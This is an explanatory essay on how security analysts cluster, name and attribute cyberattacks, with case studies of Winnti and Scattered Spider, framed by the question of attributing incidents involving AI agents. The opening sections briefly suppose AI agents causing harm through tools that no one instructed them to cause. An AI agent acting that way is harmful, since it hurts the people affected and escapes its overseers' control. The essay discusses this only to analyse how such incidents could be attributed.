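# Attributing harmful incidents involving AI agents and loosely organized misusers

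## How security analysts group, name and attribute attacks

Cyber threat intelligence is the practice of collecting evidence about attackers and their attacks on computer systems, in order to warn potential targets and defend them. Analysts work in government agencies, security companies and the security teams of large firms. They rarely see an attacker at work, so they rely on traces such as a malicious file, the address of a server, a time of day or a list of victims. From these they work out which attacks belong together, name the group of attacks, and sometimes say who was behind it. They call this last step attribution, which means judging who or what was responsible for an event and stating how confident they are in that judgment.

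Harm involving artificial intelligence (AI) raises similar problems. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction contributed to harm. An AI incident database records such events so that researchers, companies and lawmakers can search them to learn what has gone wrong before. Some incidents involve an AI agent, which is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent may cause harm that no one told it to cause. In other incidents, the harm comes from a crowd of users with no organization. Security analysts developed their methods for attackers who have plans and colleagues, and it is an open question how much of those methods still works for incidents like these.

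### Three questions in one

An analyst who says "Russian hackers broke into the ministry" has answered three questions: which events belong together, what to call the set, and who is responsible. Analysts can answer the first and leave the others open. They call the result an activity cluster, which is a set of attacks or traces that they judge to belong together, whoever is behind them.

In the SolarWinds case of 2020, intruders reached many organizations through one supplier's software. The security company Mandiant, now part of Google, quickly published what it knew about the intruders under the label UNC2452. Many months later, it merged that cluster into APT29, a group it already tracked and connected with Russia. Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, defend this order because customers got usable warnings at once and nobody had to rush the harder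 judgment of who the intruders were.

Responsibility also needs to be split into which software acted, who operated it and who is answerable for the result. On 9 February 2018, destructive malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer struck computers supporting the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, including two accused of developing parts of the malware. No court has tried the charges. Whether only the officers or also the government they served should answer for the damage is a legal and political question that files on the damaged machines could not settle. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) draws a related distinction between the adversary operator, who conducts an intrusion,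 and the adversary customer, who stands to benefit from it, though these are sometimes the same person.

### Grouping events with the Diamond Model

Caltagirone and colleagues start from a single event, in which an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (servers, domain names, email accounts) against a victim. These four features form the corners of the diamond, and each has its own confidence value. Analysts leave blank any feature they do not know, which for most events includes the adversary, at least at first.

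The lines between the corners show where an analyst can look next, and following them is called pivoting. In the paper's example, an analyst takes apart malware that a company found on its network and finds the domain name of the server that controls it. The domain leads to an IP address, the number that locates a machine on the internet. The company's firewall logs show other computers on its network that contacted that address, and the address's registration details may reveal an owner. Attackers often register under false details, but even a false identity helps if they reuse it.

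To form clusters, analysts first state the problem that the grouping should solve. They choose the features relevant to it and give each a weight, up to 1 for the most important. Then they sort the known events, add new ones as they arrive, study the groups, and periodically redraw them. The choice of problem matters because features that sort attacks by who carried them out do not always sort them by who wrote the malware, so a cluster built for one purpose can mislead a reader who needs the other.

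In an invented example, an analyst wants to know which of four intrusions came from the same attacker. The analyst gives a shared control server a weight of 1.0, a shared custom loader (a program that installs other malware) 0.8, a shared industry among the victims 0.3, and a shared public tool 0.1. Two intrusions count as linked when the weights of their shared features add up to at least 1.0.

| Intrusion | Control server | Custom loader | Victim | Public tool |
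|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Server 1 | Loader L | Bank | Mimikatz |
| B | Server 1 | None found | Hospital | Mimikatz |
| C | Server 2 | Loader L | Bank | Mimikatz |
| D | Server 3 | None found | Bank | Mimikatz |

A and B score 1.1, from the server and the public tool. A and C score 1.2, from the loader, the industry and the tool. D never scores above 0.4 with any of the others, so it is excluded. B and C are in the same cluster only because each is linked to A. All they share with each other is Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download.

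Suppose analysts then learn that a hosting company had rented Server 1 to two different customers. They have to remove B from the group, but by then they may have added other attacks because they looked like B. Caltagirone and colleagues warn that an unrelated event, once inside a group, influences which other events are added. They give public tools and shared hosting as examples of what can cause the first mistake.

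### How much a shared feature proves

The weights in that example were guesses. Police analysts face the same problem with burglaries, and Porter (2014), in *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage*, sets out a better way to get them. For any feature that two crimes share, take the chance of seeing it if they have the same author and divide by the chance of seeing it if they do not:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{shared feature} \mid \text{same author})}{P(\text{shared feature} \mid \text{different authors})}$$

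A ratio of 1 means the feature is no evidence either way. The higher the ratio, the stronger the case for a common author.

If 80% of attackers always use Mimikatz, a common tool, and the other 20% never do, two attacks by the same attacker will both involve it 80% of the time. Two attacks by unrelated attackers will both involve it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Finding Mimikatz in both attacks is therefore only 1.25 times as likely if the same attacker carried them out, which is very weak evidence that they are linked.

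Suppose a fifth of all pairs of attacks by the same attacker share a private server, compared with one in 10,000 pairs of attacks by unrelated attackers. The ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.0001, or 2,000.

These ratios must be multiplied by the prior odds, meaning the odds of a common author before anyone looks at the evidence. If one random pair of intrusions in 1,000 has a common author, those odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 1.25 for Mimikatz leaves a probability of about 0.13%. Multiplying by 2,000 for the server instead gives odds of roughly 2 to 1, which still leaves about one chance in three that the link is false. Adding a shared custom loader with a ratio of 100 would raise the odds to about 200 to 1, provided that the loader and the server are independent pieces of evidence. Porter concedes that independence is likely to fail in practice, though models that assume it can still do well.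 Independence would fail badly if a criminal supplier rented out the loader and the server together.

Porter also calculates the threshold for declaring a link, by multiplying the prior odds against a link by the harm of a false link divided by the harm of a missed one. If the two harms are equal, the threshold in this example is 999, and the evidence from the private server exceeds it. If a false link is five times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold rises to 4,995 and the server alone is not enough. A company deciding whether to block an address and a government deciding whether to impose sanctions can therefore correctly reach different decisions from the same evidence.

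One of Porter's models, tested on real records of break-ins, found 82% of the true links while wrongly linking 5% of the unrelated pairs. The model is useful for ranking leads but far too unreliable for making accusations, because among 100,000 pairs with 100 true links, it would find 82 of them and about 5,000 false ones. The approach also assumes that offenders behave consistently, that they differ from one another, and that investigators can record what they did. With AI agents, the assumption that offenders differ looks the weakest of the three, because strangers who run the same model may leave much the same traces.

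Security companies have automated the weighting. Berninger (2019), in *Going ATOMIC*, describes a Mandiant system that gives more weight to features few groups share and less to common ones. Spear-phishing (sending deceptive emails to chosen people) gets almost no weight because nearly every group does it. To learn how much malware should count compared with, say, the location of a server, the team split well-established groups into artificial fragments and trained a model to tell which fragments came from the same group. This addressed a shortage of examples, but the answers used for training were the analysts' own earlier groupings, so the model would learn any mistakes in them.

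A more recent proposal, *ARCANE* (2026), begins with equal probabilities for every known actor and updates them as evidence comes in. It also gives older evidence less weight when comparing campaigns. At a decay rate of 1% a day, a match from a year ago would keep less than 3% of its weight, which is sensible given how often attackers change tools and servers. However, the probabilities for the known actors must add up to one, so the formula can only attribute a newcomer's attack to an actor already on the list.

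### From provisional label to actor label

Companies have little evidence at first, so they usually begin by giving an activity cluster a provisional label while they do not know who is behind it. They may later replace it with an actor label, which attributes the cluster to one lasting group or person.

Mandiant gives each uncategorized cluster of activity a provisional label made up of UNC, for "uncategorized", and a number. In 2019 the company had 50 named groups and thousands of these clusters. A cluster could grow, merge with another or "graduate" to a name of its own. Before it graduated, analysts had to understand how the group operated in each phase of an attack and connect it with a state-aligned program or a criminal operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gives graduates two-word names, so APT29 has become ICE RELIC. It keeps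 the UNC numbers for early investigations.

Microsoft (2023) labels a cluster of activity with the word Storm and a four-digit number until it has high confidence about the origin or identity of the actor. Before giving a full name, it tries to learn the actor's infrastructure, tools, victims and motive. Microsoft says some Storm names may last indefinitely. These names accurately describe the result of many investigations, which identify a cluster of activity but not who is responsible.

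Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds an intermediate stage. Its analysts usually open a cluster once they have two related events, such as two banks receiving the same malicious file, and they must write down why they think the connection is more than coincidence. They promote the cluster to a "temporary threat group" once they are confident that a single actor is involved. This normally takes at least six months of observation, but can take less if the evidence is unusually rich.

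The fullest public account of the whole process comes from TrendAI, a business unit of the security company Trend Micro. Hilt, in *Threat Attribution Framework*, explains that each type of evidence has a standard score, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A single IP address scores D4 because attackers rent, share and discard addresses. A custom malware loader scores A2 because someone had to build it and will probably use it again. Repeated targeting of one industry scores B2 because it suggests a strategy, though many actors might have the same one. TrendAI's analysts may not adjust these scores during a case, whereas Unit 42 allows it, for instance when an address is written into the malware. TrendAI requires analysts to base their confidence on several pieces of evidence spread across the corners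 of the Diamond Model. They must also build the strongest alternative explanation they can, and rule it out with evidence before raising their confidence.

Until then the cluster has a label such as SHADOW-EARTH-007, where EARTH stands for espionage and 007 is a serial number. If the evidence becomes strong enough, a review board can approve a permanent name, such as Hilt's example, Earth Demon. Hilt stresses that a SHADOW label does not identify the attacker. However, the label usually assigns a motive. TrendAI has a term for an unknown motive (AETHER) but none for the absence of a motive. This gap goes back to the first axiom of the Diamond Model, which holds that behind every intrusion event there is an adversary taking a step toward an intended goal. That assumption is safe for spies and thieves, but when an AI agent does something nobody intended, an analyst who fills in the model's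 adversary corner as usual may attribute the event to a plan that did not exist.

### Confidence levels and false flags

It is easy to confuse how likely a claim is with how confident an analyst is in the basis for that judgment. *ICD 203*, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's standard for analytic writing, requires analysts to explain both. An analyst might think it 90% likely that the same attacker carried out two intrusions, yet have low confidence in that estimate because it rests on one log file from one victim. Collier and Ronis add that confidence depends on how specific the claim is. A team may be highly confident that a Russian state sponsor was involved but much less sure which Russian group carried out the attack.

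Google's platform uses confidence levels for membership of a cluster. According to Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution*, "Confirmed" means full confidence that an activity belongs to a group, "Suspected" means high or moderate confidence in a link, and "Possible Association" means low confidence. Some users of such scales see room for improvement, and the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, called for serious thought about refining or replacing them.

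No scale helps much if the attacker planted the evidence to make analysts blame someone else. Such evidence is called a false flag, and the Olympic Destroyer malware contained a very good one. Programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a hidden record of the tools used, called the Rich header. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a group that researchers link to North Korea. Security Affairs quoted the security company Kaspersky as finding a 100% match with Lazarus and no overlap with any other file it knew.

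Kaspersky then checked the header against the rest of the program. The header listed the tools of Visual Studio 6, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools were current, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Another version of the wiper, which reached a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, had a header that looked genuine. Kaspersky guesses that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it. It is a little unclear how close the trick came to working, because Kaspersky wrote in its technical article that the match had felt like a false flag from the beginning, but in a press release that the match had first led researchers to the preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible.

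The likelihood ratio shows why the forgery was well chosen. If two files from the same group share a header half the time, and files from unrelated authors share one by accident once in a million pairs, the ratio is 500,000. If there is also a 1% chance that an unrelated attacker copied the header deliberately, the ratio drops to about 50. Almost all the apparent strength of the evidence came from assuming that nobody would forge it, and a forger who knows how analysts work will pick the rarest feature available.

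### What names are for, and how they mislead

Analysts still name attackers partly because few people can keep track of thousands of numbered clusters. Google gave up its own numbered actor labels for that reason. A name also helps analysts use one victim's experience to warn others which tools to look for and which addresses to block. Governments can use a name to connect years of technical reports to people they can charge or sanction. The U.S. Department of Justice, for example, listed four labels that researchers had used for the accused officers and their associates, including Sandworm Team and Voodoo Bear.

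Most defenders need much less than that. Collier and Ronis think a small organization that only wants to detect and block attacks may never need to do more than link the traces. In *Advanced Persistent Threats*, Saha (2025) interviewed security practitioners and likewise found that understanding attackers' methods was more valuable than identifying the group.

Security companies also often give the same actor different names. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* gives the example of an actor that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and others may call Cozy Bear, APT29 or UNC2452. Each of these is an alias, another name said to refer to the same actor. Tables of aliases are convenient, but they overstate how closely the names match. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that actors tracked by different organizations can rarely be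 matched exactly, because no two organizations see the same part of the threat landscape. Two companies' clusters may overlap heavily and still contain different attacks. If readers treat the names as interchangeable, errors in each cluster carry over to the other, which is part of what happened with the name Winnti.

The general mistake is reification, which means treating an analyst's category as a real thing with its own members, plans and motives. According to Hilt, taking actor names for facts creates a false sense of certainty that skews priorities and weakens planning. Even careful people can make this mistake. If the invented cluster of A, B and C is named Iron Heron, readers will learn that Iron Heron attacks both banks and hospitals, and someone will ask why it moved into health care. But the hospital attack is in the cluster only because of a shared server. If a hosting company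 rented that server to two customers, no single group moved from banks to health care.

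## Winnti: a malware name that became a group name

In the autumn of 2011, a Trojan (a program that gives an outsider control of a computer) turned up on the machines of many people who played the same online game. It had arrived through the game's official update server, and some people suspected the publisher of spying on its players. The publisher asked Kaspersky to investigate. Kaspersky concluded that criminals had targeted the game company and infected the players by mistake.

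Kaspersky found similar programs in its own malware collection and treated them as one family. Symantec, another security company, had already named the malware Winnti, so Kaspersky kept the name. Kaspersky also needed a name for the attackers, and its 2013 paper *Winnti. More than just a game* says the researchers "ended up calling them 'the Winnti group'".

This grouping was reasonable at the time and rested on more than the malware. The malware had infected at least 35 companies, and the attackers focused heavily on video games. They stole digital certificates, which verify who published a program, and used one victim's certificate to disguise malware sent to the next. They also set up their control servers' domain names in an unusual way.

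According to the same report, however, certificates stolen from the game companies had also appeared in a 2011 attack on South Korean social networks and in attacks on Tibetan and Uyghur activists. Kaspersky thought other groups were behind these attacks, and that the Winnti group either had close contacts with them or sold certificates on the black market. Attackers who trade certificates might also trade malware.

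### Several groups with the same malware

Over the next few years, researchers attached more and more intrusions to the name. *What even is Winnti?*, a critical history by Gordon, a threat analyst in the defence sector, traces this process. In 2015, Kaspersky connected Winnti malware with research on a group called Axiom. In 2016, the security company Cylance linked Winnti to a cluster called PassCV, based on stolen certificates. In 2017, Trend Micro described Winnti as a criminal group that had once made fake antivirus programs, based on domain registrations. By 2020, Gordon counted at least 15 other names linked to Winnti, some of which probably belonged to separate groups.

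Each link had some basis, but the basis differed from link to link, so two intrusions could end up in the group with nothing in common, like B and C in the invented example.

Microsoft took the opposite course in January 2017 and described two groups that used Winnti. One, BARIUM, befriended its targets on social media and then sent them malicious files. Most of its victims were in games, multimedia and internet content. The other, LEAD, spied on manufacturers, drug companies and universities. It tended to email the Winnti installer straight to its victims, or to guess passwords until it got into a server. A copy of Microsoft's descriptions kept by MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data, adds that BARIUM began with other malware and used Winnti later to keep its access. An analyst who arrived late might therefore have found only Winnti, which would not have shown which of the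 two groups was responsible.

Suppose 80% of pairs of intrusions by the same attacker share Winnti, compared with one in 10,000 pairs by unrelated attackers. Porter's likelihood ratio is then 8,000, and with the earlier prior odds of 1 to 999, the probability that the same attacker carried out both intrusions is about 89%. If the malware spreads to other groups, so that one in 100 unrelated pairs share it, the ratio falls to 80 and the probability to about 7%. The malware does not have to change, so an analyst who studies only the malware will not notice the drop. The same problem arises with AI agent tools that many attackers share.

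Researchers disagreed about what the sharing meant. 401TRG's *Burning Umbrella*, a 2018 report from a team at the security company ProtectWise, placed several hacking teams under one "Winnti umbrella" and connected them, with high confidence, to Chinese state intelligence. Part of the evidence was that attackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their own IP addresses, which all fell in one block that 401TRG located in the Xicheng District of Beijing. But the block holds more than half a million addresses, so this is weak evidence that the attackers shared an office or an employer.

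Others described a looser arrangement. According to Google Cloud's *Winnti* (2019), the industry had come to agree on tracking the malware's users as separate clusters, based on the hypothesis that a small number of actors shared or bought it. CERT-EU's *Extended use of the likely Chinese Winnti malware* (2019), a memo from the cybersecurity team of the EU institutions, suggests that criminals probably wrote the malware and other actors later adapted it. All three accounts are compatible with several teams using Winnti, but they differ on how closely those teams were connected. To settle that, analysts would need evidence about people and money, which the malware does not provide.

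### What the label cost, and why it survived

ESET (2019), a Slovak security company, kept the name "Winnti Group" because Kaspersky had used it first. ESET accepted that several groups might be using the malware, but called them potential subgroups because it saw no evidence that they were completely isolated from each other. It defined the group mainly by malware and techniques, and broadly enough to include them all. Such a definition is almost impossible to disprove, because anyone who obtained the malware and used it in a similar way would count as a member.

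By 2019 the Winnti name covered so much espionage that a money-making scheme looked out of character for the group. ESET's researchers were surprised to find a program for mining cryptocurrency when they decrypted the last stage of an attack on game developers. They guessed that the mining paid for servers, but allowed that the group or one of its subgroups might simply want money. Kaspersky's original report had already described three ways for the attackers to make money from games, including selling in-game gold.

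A merged label like "Winnti" is also a poor guide for defenders, because it covers groups that call for different precautions. A drug company worried about LEAD should check the passwords on its servers, while a game studio worried about BARIUM should warn its staff about strangers on social media. Gordon concluded that "Winnti" no longer stood for any particular targets, tools or techniques, and perhaps no longer for a group of people.

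As a name for malware, though, Winnti worked well. The security team at the German company Thyssenkrupp published a script that sends a greeting to a computer and checks whether Winnti replies. Anyone could use it without knowing who had installed the malware. BfV's *Bedrohung der deutschen Wirtschaft durch Cyberangriffe der Gruppe WinNTI* (December 2019), a warning from Germany's domestic intelligence agency, blamed a group called WinNTI for attacks with "malware of the same name". A company could act on the information about the malware even if the warning was wrong about the group.

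Winnti is still used as a group name, although the evidence no longer supports a single group. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, still had an entry for the group, *Winnti Group* (2017), when MITRE last edited that entry in April 2025. But its entry for the malware, *Winnti for Windows* (2017), lists multiple groups as likely users. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of technology and manufacturing companies in Asia, Europe, and North America* (2022) names the "Winnti Umbrella" as the attacker in an espionage campaign.

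Researchers keep using the name partly because years of reports use it, and anyone who drops it will have trouble finding them. Nobody has the authority to retire it, since each company can only change its own usage. In 2016, Symantec tried to separate the two meanings by calling the group Blackfly, but other companies did not follow. Gordon also suspects that a famous name attracts attention to a report. He advises researchers to ask whoever coined a name what it covers, and to use a name of their own if their cluster is different.

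### Measuring the alias problem

Winnti might be an unusually bad case. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) examines how common the problem is, using 3,287 names for attackers collected from 15 sources covering 13,371 reports. The title refers to the Greek names for the evening star and the morning star, both of which are the planet Venus.

They first removed differences in spelling and punctuation, so that "APT 32" and "apt32" became one name. Then they linked two names whenever any of eight published mappings (lists of aliases) gave one as an alias of the other. Names connected by any chain of links formed an alias cluster, which was supposed to represent one actor.

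The result was 977 alias clusters, with an average of about 3.4 names each. Of the clusters, 62% contained a single name, 90% contained four or fewer, and 2% contained 15 or more. These figures describe the published mappings better than they describe attackers because, as Roa and colleagues acknowledge, a cluster with one name may be an actor whose other names nobody has matched yet.

The growth in aliases was just as uneven. Over 25 years, the typical actor went from one name to fewer than three. A few reached 10 to 20 names between 2012 and 2018, and later passed 30.

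Roa and colleagues then compared the number of names in each cluster with five other quantities. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures whether they tend to rise together, even if not in a straight line. For both, a value of 1 is a perfect match.

| Compared with the number of names | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Reports mentioning the actor | 0.92 | 0.83 |
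| Companies reporting on the actor | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Years of study | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Regions attacked | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Industries attacked | 0.71 | 0.27 |

The weak Spearman figures for regions and industries suggest that a few extreme cases produced the high Pearson figures beside them. The correlation of 0.92 with reports is much more consistent, but the data do not show that companies create aliases by writing so many reports.

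Many security companies will notice an attacker who breaks into hundreds of organizations, and each may write its own reports and choose its own name for the attacker. The attacker's activity would then explain both the number of names and the number of reports. The method also creates part of the correlation, because a report counts toward a cluster if it mentions any of the cluster's names. Suppose two unrelated actors have 10 names and 50 reports each. If someone wrongly lists them as aliases, they become one actor with 20 names and up to 100 reports. Such false links raise both totals, which can make the correlation look stronger. Recalculating the correlation without the doubtful links would show how much of the 0.92 depends on them.

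### How one link merged two sets of actors

The largest alias cluster contains many names that researchers associate with China's military. It also contains Lazarus and Andariel, which researchers usually connect with North Korea. A single link joins the two parts. In its profile of an actor it calls Bronze Edison, the security company Secureworks listed as an alias Dark Seoul, which is the name of an operation on the North Korean side of the cluster.

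If every name in a cluster of *n* names refers to the same actor, the cluster contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of aliases. For this cluster, Roa and colleagues calculate:

$$\frac{514 \times 513}{2} = 131{,}841$$

Removing the link leaves one cluster of 400 names and another of 114. These contain 79,800 and 6,441 pairs, or 86,241 in total. The other 45,600 pairs (400 × 114) existed only because of that one line in a profile. They made up almost 35% of all the pairs, and each one equated a name on the Chinese side with a name on the North Korean side. Elsewhere, the paper gives the size of the largest cluster as 520, but this calculation works only with 514.

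The link is probably false. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft, CrowdStrike Partner to Bring Clarity to Threat Actor Identities* (2025) reports that Microsoft's list gives DarkSeoul as another name for Onyx Sleet, a North Korean actor. Roa and colleagues more cautiously call the association weak, and point out that outsiders generally cannot tell from public information whether a company's claim about an alias is correct.

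False links do more damage when analysts combine what they know about each alias. In one example from the study, four names were linked to six malware families, while the larger cluster they belonged to had 81 names and 321 families. Roa and colleagues present this as a gain in intelligence, but if a false link holds the cluster together, some of the extra malware belongs to another actor.

A computer can list every link whose removal would split a cluster. This helps choose which links to check, but it does not show which are wrong, since a correct cluster of two names is also held together by a single link. The method is also of little help with Winnti, because Roa and colleagues found the names around it so densely connected that no clear boundary appeared between the groups. Many of those links reflect real connections, such as the one between Axiom and the old Winnti label, but it is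 a mistake to read every connection as meaning that two names refer to the same actor.

Two other errors in the study have the same origin. Grizzly Steppe was the US government's name for an operation in which two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29, broke into a political party's systems. APT29 got in during the summer of 2015 and APT28 the following spring. One source, MISP, listed the operation as an alias of APT29. Since the operation was also linked to APT28, this merged two groups that the government had treated as separate.

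The other error arose because researchers happened to use the name Operation Daybreak for two campaigns, one by the group DarkHotel and the other by APT37. ETDA, a Thai government agency, warns in both groups' entries in its encyclopedia of attackers that these were different operations. But the study's data included the link between Operation Daybreak and DarkHotel without the warning, so the study merged the two groups.

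Many provisional labels stay in the mappings after analysts have settled on an actor, so a surplus name isn't always an error. One cluster contains UNC2630, TEMP.BOTTLE and APT5, all from Mandiant. The extra names make the actor look more confusing than it is, but deleting the old ones would be worse, because they are often the only way to connect an early report and its technical evidence with what analysts learned later. Adding a date to each old label and a note that it is no longer in use would remove most of the confusion.

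### The case for a common standard

One remedy is for everyone to use the same names. Dulaunoy and Bourmeau (2024) propose rules for this in *Recommendations on Naming Threat Actors*. Before inventing a name, an analyst must check existing ones and reuse any that matches. A new name should be a single word that is not in the dictionary. It must not come from the attacker's tools or techniques, a rule that would have prevented "Winnti Group". They also recommend a shared public registry and complain that companies often don't explain why or when they chose a name. MISP announced the rules as a standard in *Introducing the MISP Threat Actor Naming Standard* (2024), although the document was an informational draft set to expire after six months.

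The rule about reuse is the hardest to follow because it applies when a new actor "matches" an old one, and analysts disagree about whether two clusters match. Researchers caused much of the trouble with "Winnti" by reusing the name too freely, which is why Gordon recommends a separate name when in doubt. His advice produces more aliases than the MISP rule but risks fewer false merges. Extra aliases seem easier to repair, because analysts can link two names later, whereas separating two actors means going back through every report that used the shared name.

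Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* makes a more ambitious proposal: one public naming system that no company owns. It points out that doctors have an international classification of diseases and NATO has standard names for foreign aircraft and missiles, and suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of will to agree. It argues that security companies prefer their own names because they are good marketing, and that these names can mislead. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon sound related, but the first spied on telecommunications companies and the second prepared to disrupt American infrastructure.

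Roa and colleagues accept that the industry might agree on a convention, but doubt that companies could apply it. The main obstacle they see is limited access to telemetry, the technical records that a company collects from its own systems or customers. An intrusion happens once, on particular machines, so a company without records from those machines cannot check another company's account of it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their records private, and laws on customer data or national security may prohibit sharing them.

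This reply seems to me to be decisive against any rule that simply orders companies to use the same name for the same actor.

 It has less force against marketing names, since a company could give up "Typhoon" and "Panda" without showing anyone its records.

Companies can also compare records in private. In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, another large security company, published a joint mapping of their names for threat actors. Their analysts matched more than 80 actors together, whereas most earlier mappings came from outsiders comparing public reports. Neither company wanted a single standard, which CrowdStrike called impractical and perhaps impossible. Direct comparison should catch mistakes like the two Operation Daybreaks, but it covers only what the participants have seen. Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report Volume 2025 Number 4* (2025) welcomed the mapping and noted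 that Secureworks had published its own since 2020. The doubtful alias for Bronze Edison came from a Secureworks profile, so a company's own analysts can also get a link wrong.

Mappings would be safer if they recorded the type of each link. "Same actor", "overlapping activity", "used this malware" and "took part in this operation" are different claims, and only the first justifies merging two profiles. With these categories, a mapping could have linked Grizzly Steppe to both Russian groups without merging them, and linked both BARIUM and LEAD to Winnti.

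Progress in 2026 has been modest. In July, Google Threat Intelligence Group began replacing the separate naming systems of Mandiant and Google's Threat Analysis Group with a single one. It kept the old names searchable and preserved other companies' aliases. This reduces confusion inside Google but gives the industry one more convention to translate, according to TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats*.

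The new system also departs from the MISP proposal. Dulaunoy and Bourmeau gave APT-1 as an example of a good name, but Google Threat Intelligence Group used APT1 as an example of a label that gives defenders too little information. Dulaunoy and Bourmeau's best-known example of a name that causes confusion between an attacker and its malware was Turla, and Google's list includes TURLA RELIC. APT41, the name the security company FireEye introduced in 2019 for part of the Winnti activity, is now SPIRE CASTLE.

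## Scattered Spider: a loose online community tracked as one group

Scattered Spider is analysts' name for shifting sets of hackers, mostly young and English-speaking, who have broken into phone companies, casinos and retailers since 2022. Winnti spread as a group name because many attackers used the same malware, but the Scattered Spider hackers used little malware at first, and their attacks were linked mostly by a shared way of tricking people. Many of the hackers come from the Com, which Krebs (2025) describes in *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* as a mostly English-language cybercriminal community spread across a great many Telegram and Discord chat groups.

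In a typical early attack, an employee received a text message or phone call that seemed to come from the company's IT department and led to a fake login page. The employee typed in a password and a one-time code, and the attackers used both before the code expired. Often they wanted to carry out a SIM swap, which moves a victim's phone number to a SIM card the attacker controls, so that the attacker receives the victim's security codes. With those codes they could empty cryptocurrency accounts. From 2023, some of them also stole or encrypted companies' data and demanded a ransom.

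### The evidence that first grouped the attacks

In July 2022, a customer asked the security company Group-IB about a phishing attack. Group-IB examined the fake login page and found an image that also appears on real login pages from Okta, a company whose software manages employees' logins. The image alone would have matched many innocent sites, so Group-IB combined it with the name of a folder on the phishing site and found 169 domain names. All of them ran the same phishing kit, a ready-made package for setting up fake login pages. Group-IB named the campaign 0ktapus.

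People can copy a phishing kit, just as they can copy malware. Group-IB got its copy because the attackers had shared the kit through a file-sharing site and one of them checked the link with a public malware scanner. But the kit also sent the stolen logins to a Telegram channel, and people who collect stolen passwords in one place probably know each other, so there was fairly good evidence of a real group behind this one campaign. Group-IB counted 9,931 stolen logins from campaigns since March 2022.

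CrowdStrike's *Not a SIMulation*, from December 2022, describes intrusions that the company observed from inside the networks of phone companies and the outsourcing firms that work for them. Many of the same passwords, file names and internet providers turned up in several investigations. When one victim shut them out, the attackers moved on to another company in the same industry. CrowdStrike attributed the campaign with low confidence to an actor it called Scattered Spider.

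These clues differ a lot in strength. The attackers' computers often had names made up of "DESKTOP-" and seven letters or digits, but Windows gives new computers names like that by default, so this is very weak evidence of a common author. The attackers also extensively used an odd password, "change.m31!!!", which is much stronger evidence. But its likelihood ratio falls if the attackers belong to chat groups where people teach each other to break into companies, because strangers may then pick up the same habits.

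The tools also changed quickly. Mandiant's *Why Are You Texting Me?* (2023) describes at least three phishing kits used in activity the company tracked under the provisional label UNC3944. The third kit produced pages nearly identical to the second's, but small differences in the code suggested that someone had made a new tool look like the old one. Anyone who can open a phishing page can copy its appearance, so the resemblance did not prove that the same people had made both kits.

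### What the attackers did and did not share

In 2026, Group-IB concluded that Scattered Spider was a number of small teams rather than a single group. None of the teams it had observed was much bigger than five people. They spoke English, worked mainly from the United States and Britain, and used similar tools, phone scripts and Telegram chats. Group-IB attributed the similarities to the teams having learned from the same sources. The teams had no common leader or goal, and some might not have known that the others existed. Some talked about Scattered Spider as if they weren't part of it.

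Group-IB found individual teams breaking into companies and stealing cryptocurrency at the same time, rather than dividing the work between them. One team offered Comcast employees $3,000 for access while running a separate scam against cryptocurrency users, and at least one other team also tried to bribe phone company staff. Some methods differed, though. Group-IB saw one team steal iPads from phone shops to reach the phone companies' internal tools, then call the shops to ask for the passcodes if the iPads were locked. The teams were not completely isolated, since some sold the access they gained to others. Group-IB compares them to Anonymous, the activist hacking movement whose name separate groups can use without coordinating.

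Part of this finding follows from how Group-IB chose the teams. It counted them as Scattered Spider partly because they registered similar domain names and had similar aims, and a group selected by resemblance should be expected to include some unconnected teams. Group-IB suggests that "Scattered Spider" may now mean what researchers used to mean by "the Com". I find its evidence convincing that the people under the label don't all belong to one gang, but much less convincing that the label doesn't cover a lasting gang and its imitators.

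### Advisories and court cases

Official warnings treated the label as the name of a group. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the warning *Scattered Spider* in November 2023. By July 2025, seven agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain had signed an updated version. In it, the agencies call Scattered Spider "a cybercriminal group" and list UNC3944, Scatter Swine, Oktapus, Octo Tempest, Storm-0875 and Muddled Libra as other names for it.

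The companies behind these names did not all mean the same thing by them. Group-IB now treats 0ktapus as one part of Scattered Spider. It quotes Palo Alto Networks describing Muddled Libra as another subset, and the security company Intel 471 using "Scattered Spider" for patterns seen in intrusions by different people. A reader who sees only the list of aliases could easily conclude that half a dozen companies had independently discovered the same gang.

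Prosecutors had to name individuals. In November 2024, the United States charged five men over a phishing campaign. The campaign stole more than $11 million in cryptocurrency, according to Martin (2026) in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*. All five men have now received sentences of two to ten years. The last was Tyler Buchanan, a Scot arrested in Spain, who received six years in November 2026. Buchanan admitted to phishing attacks that Krebs, in *Scattered Spider*, dates to the summer of 2022, the same period as 0ktapus.

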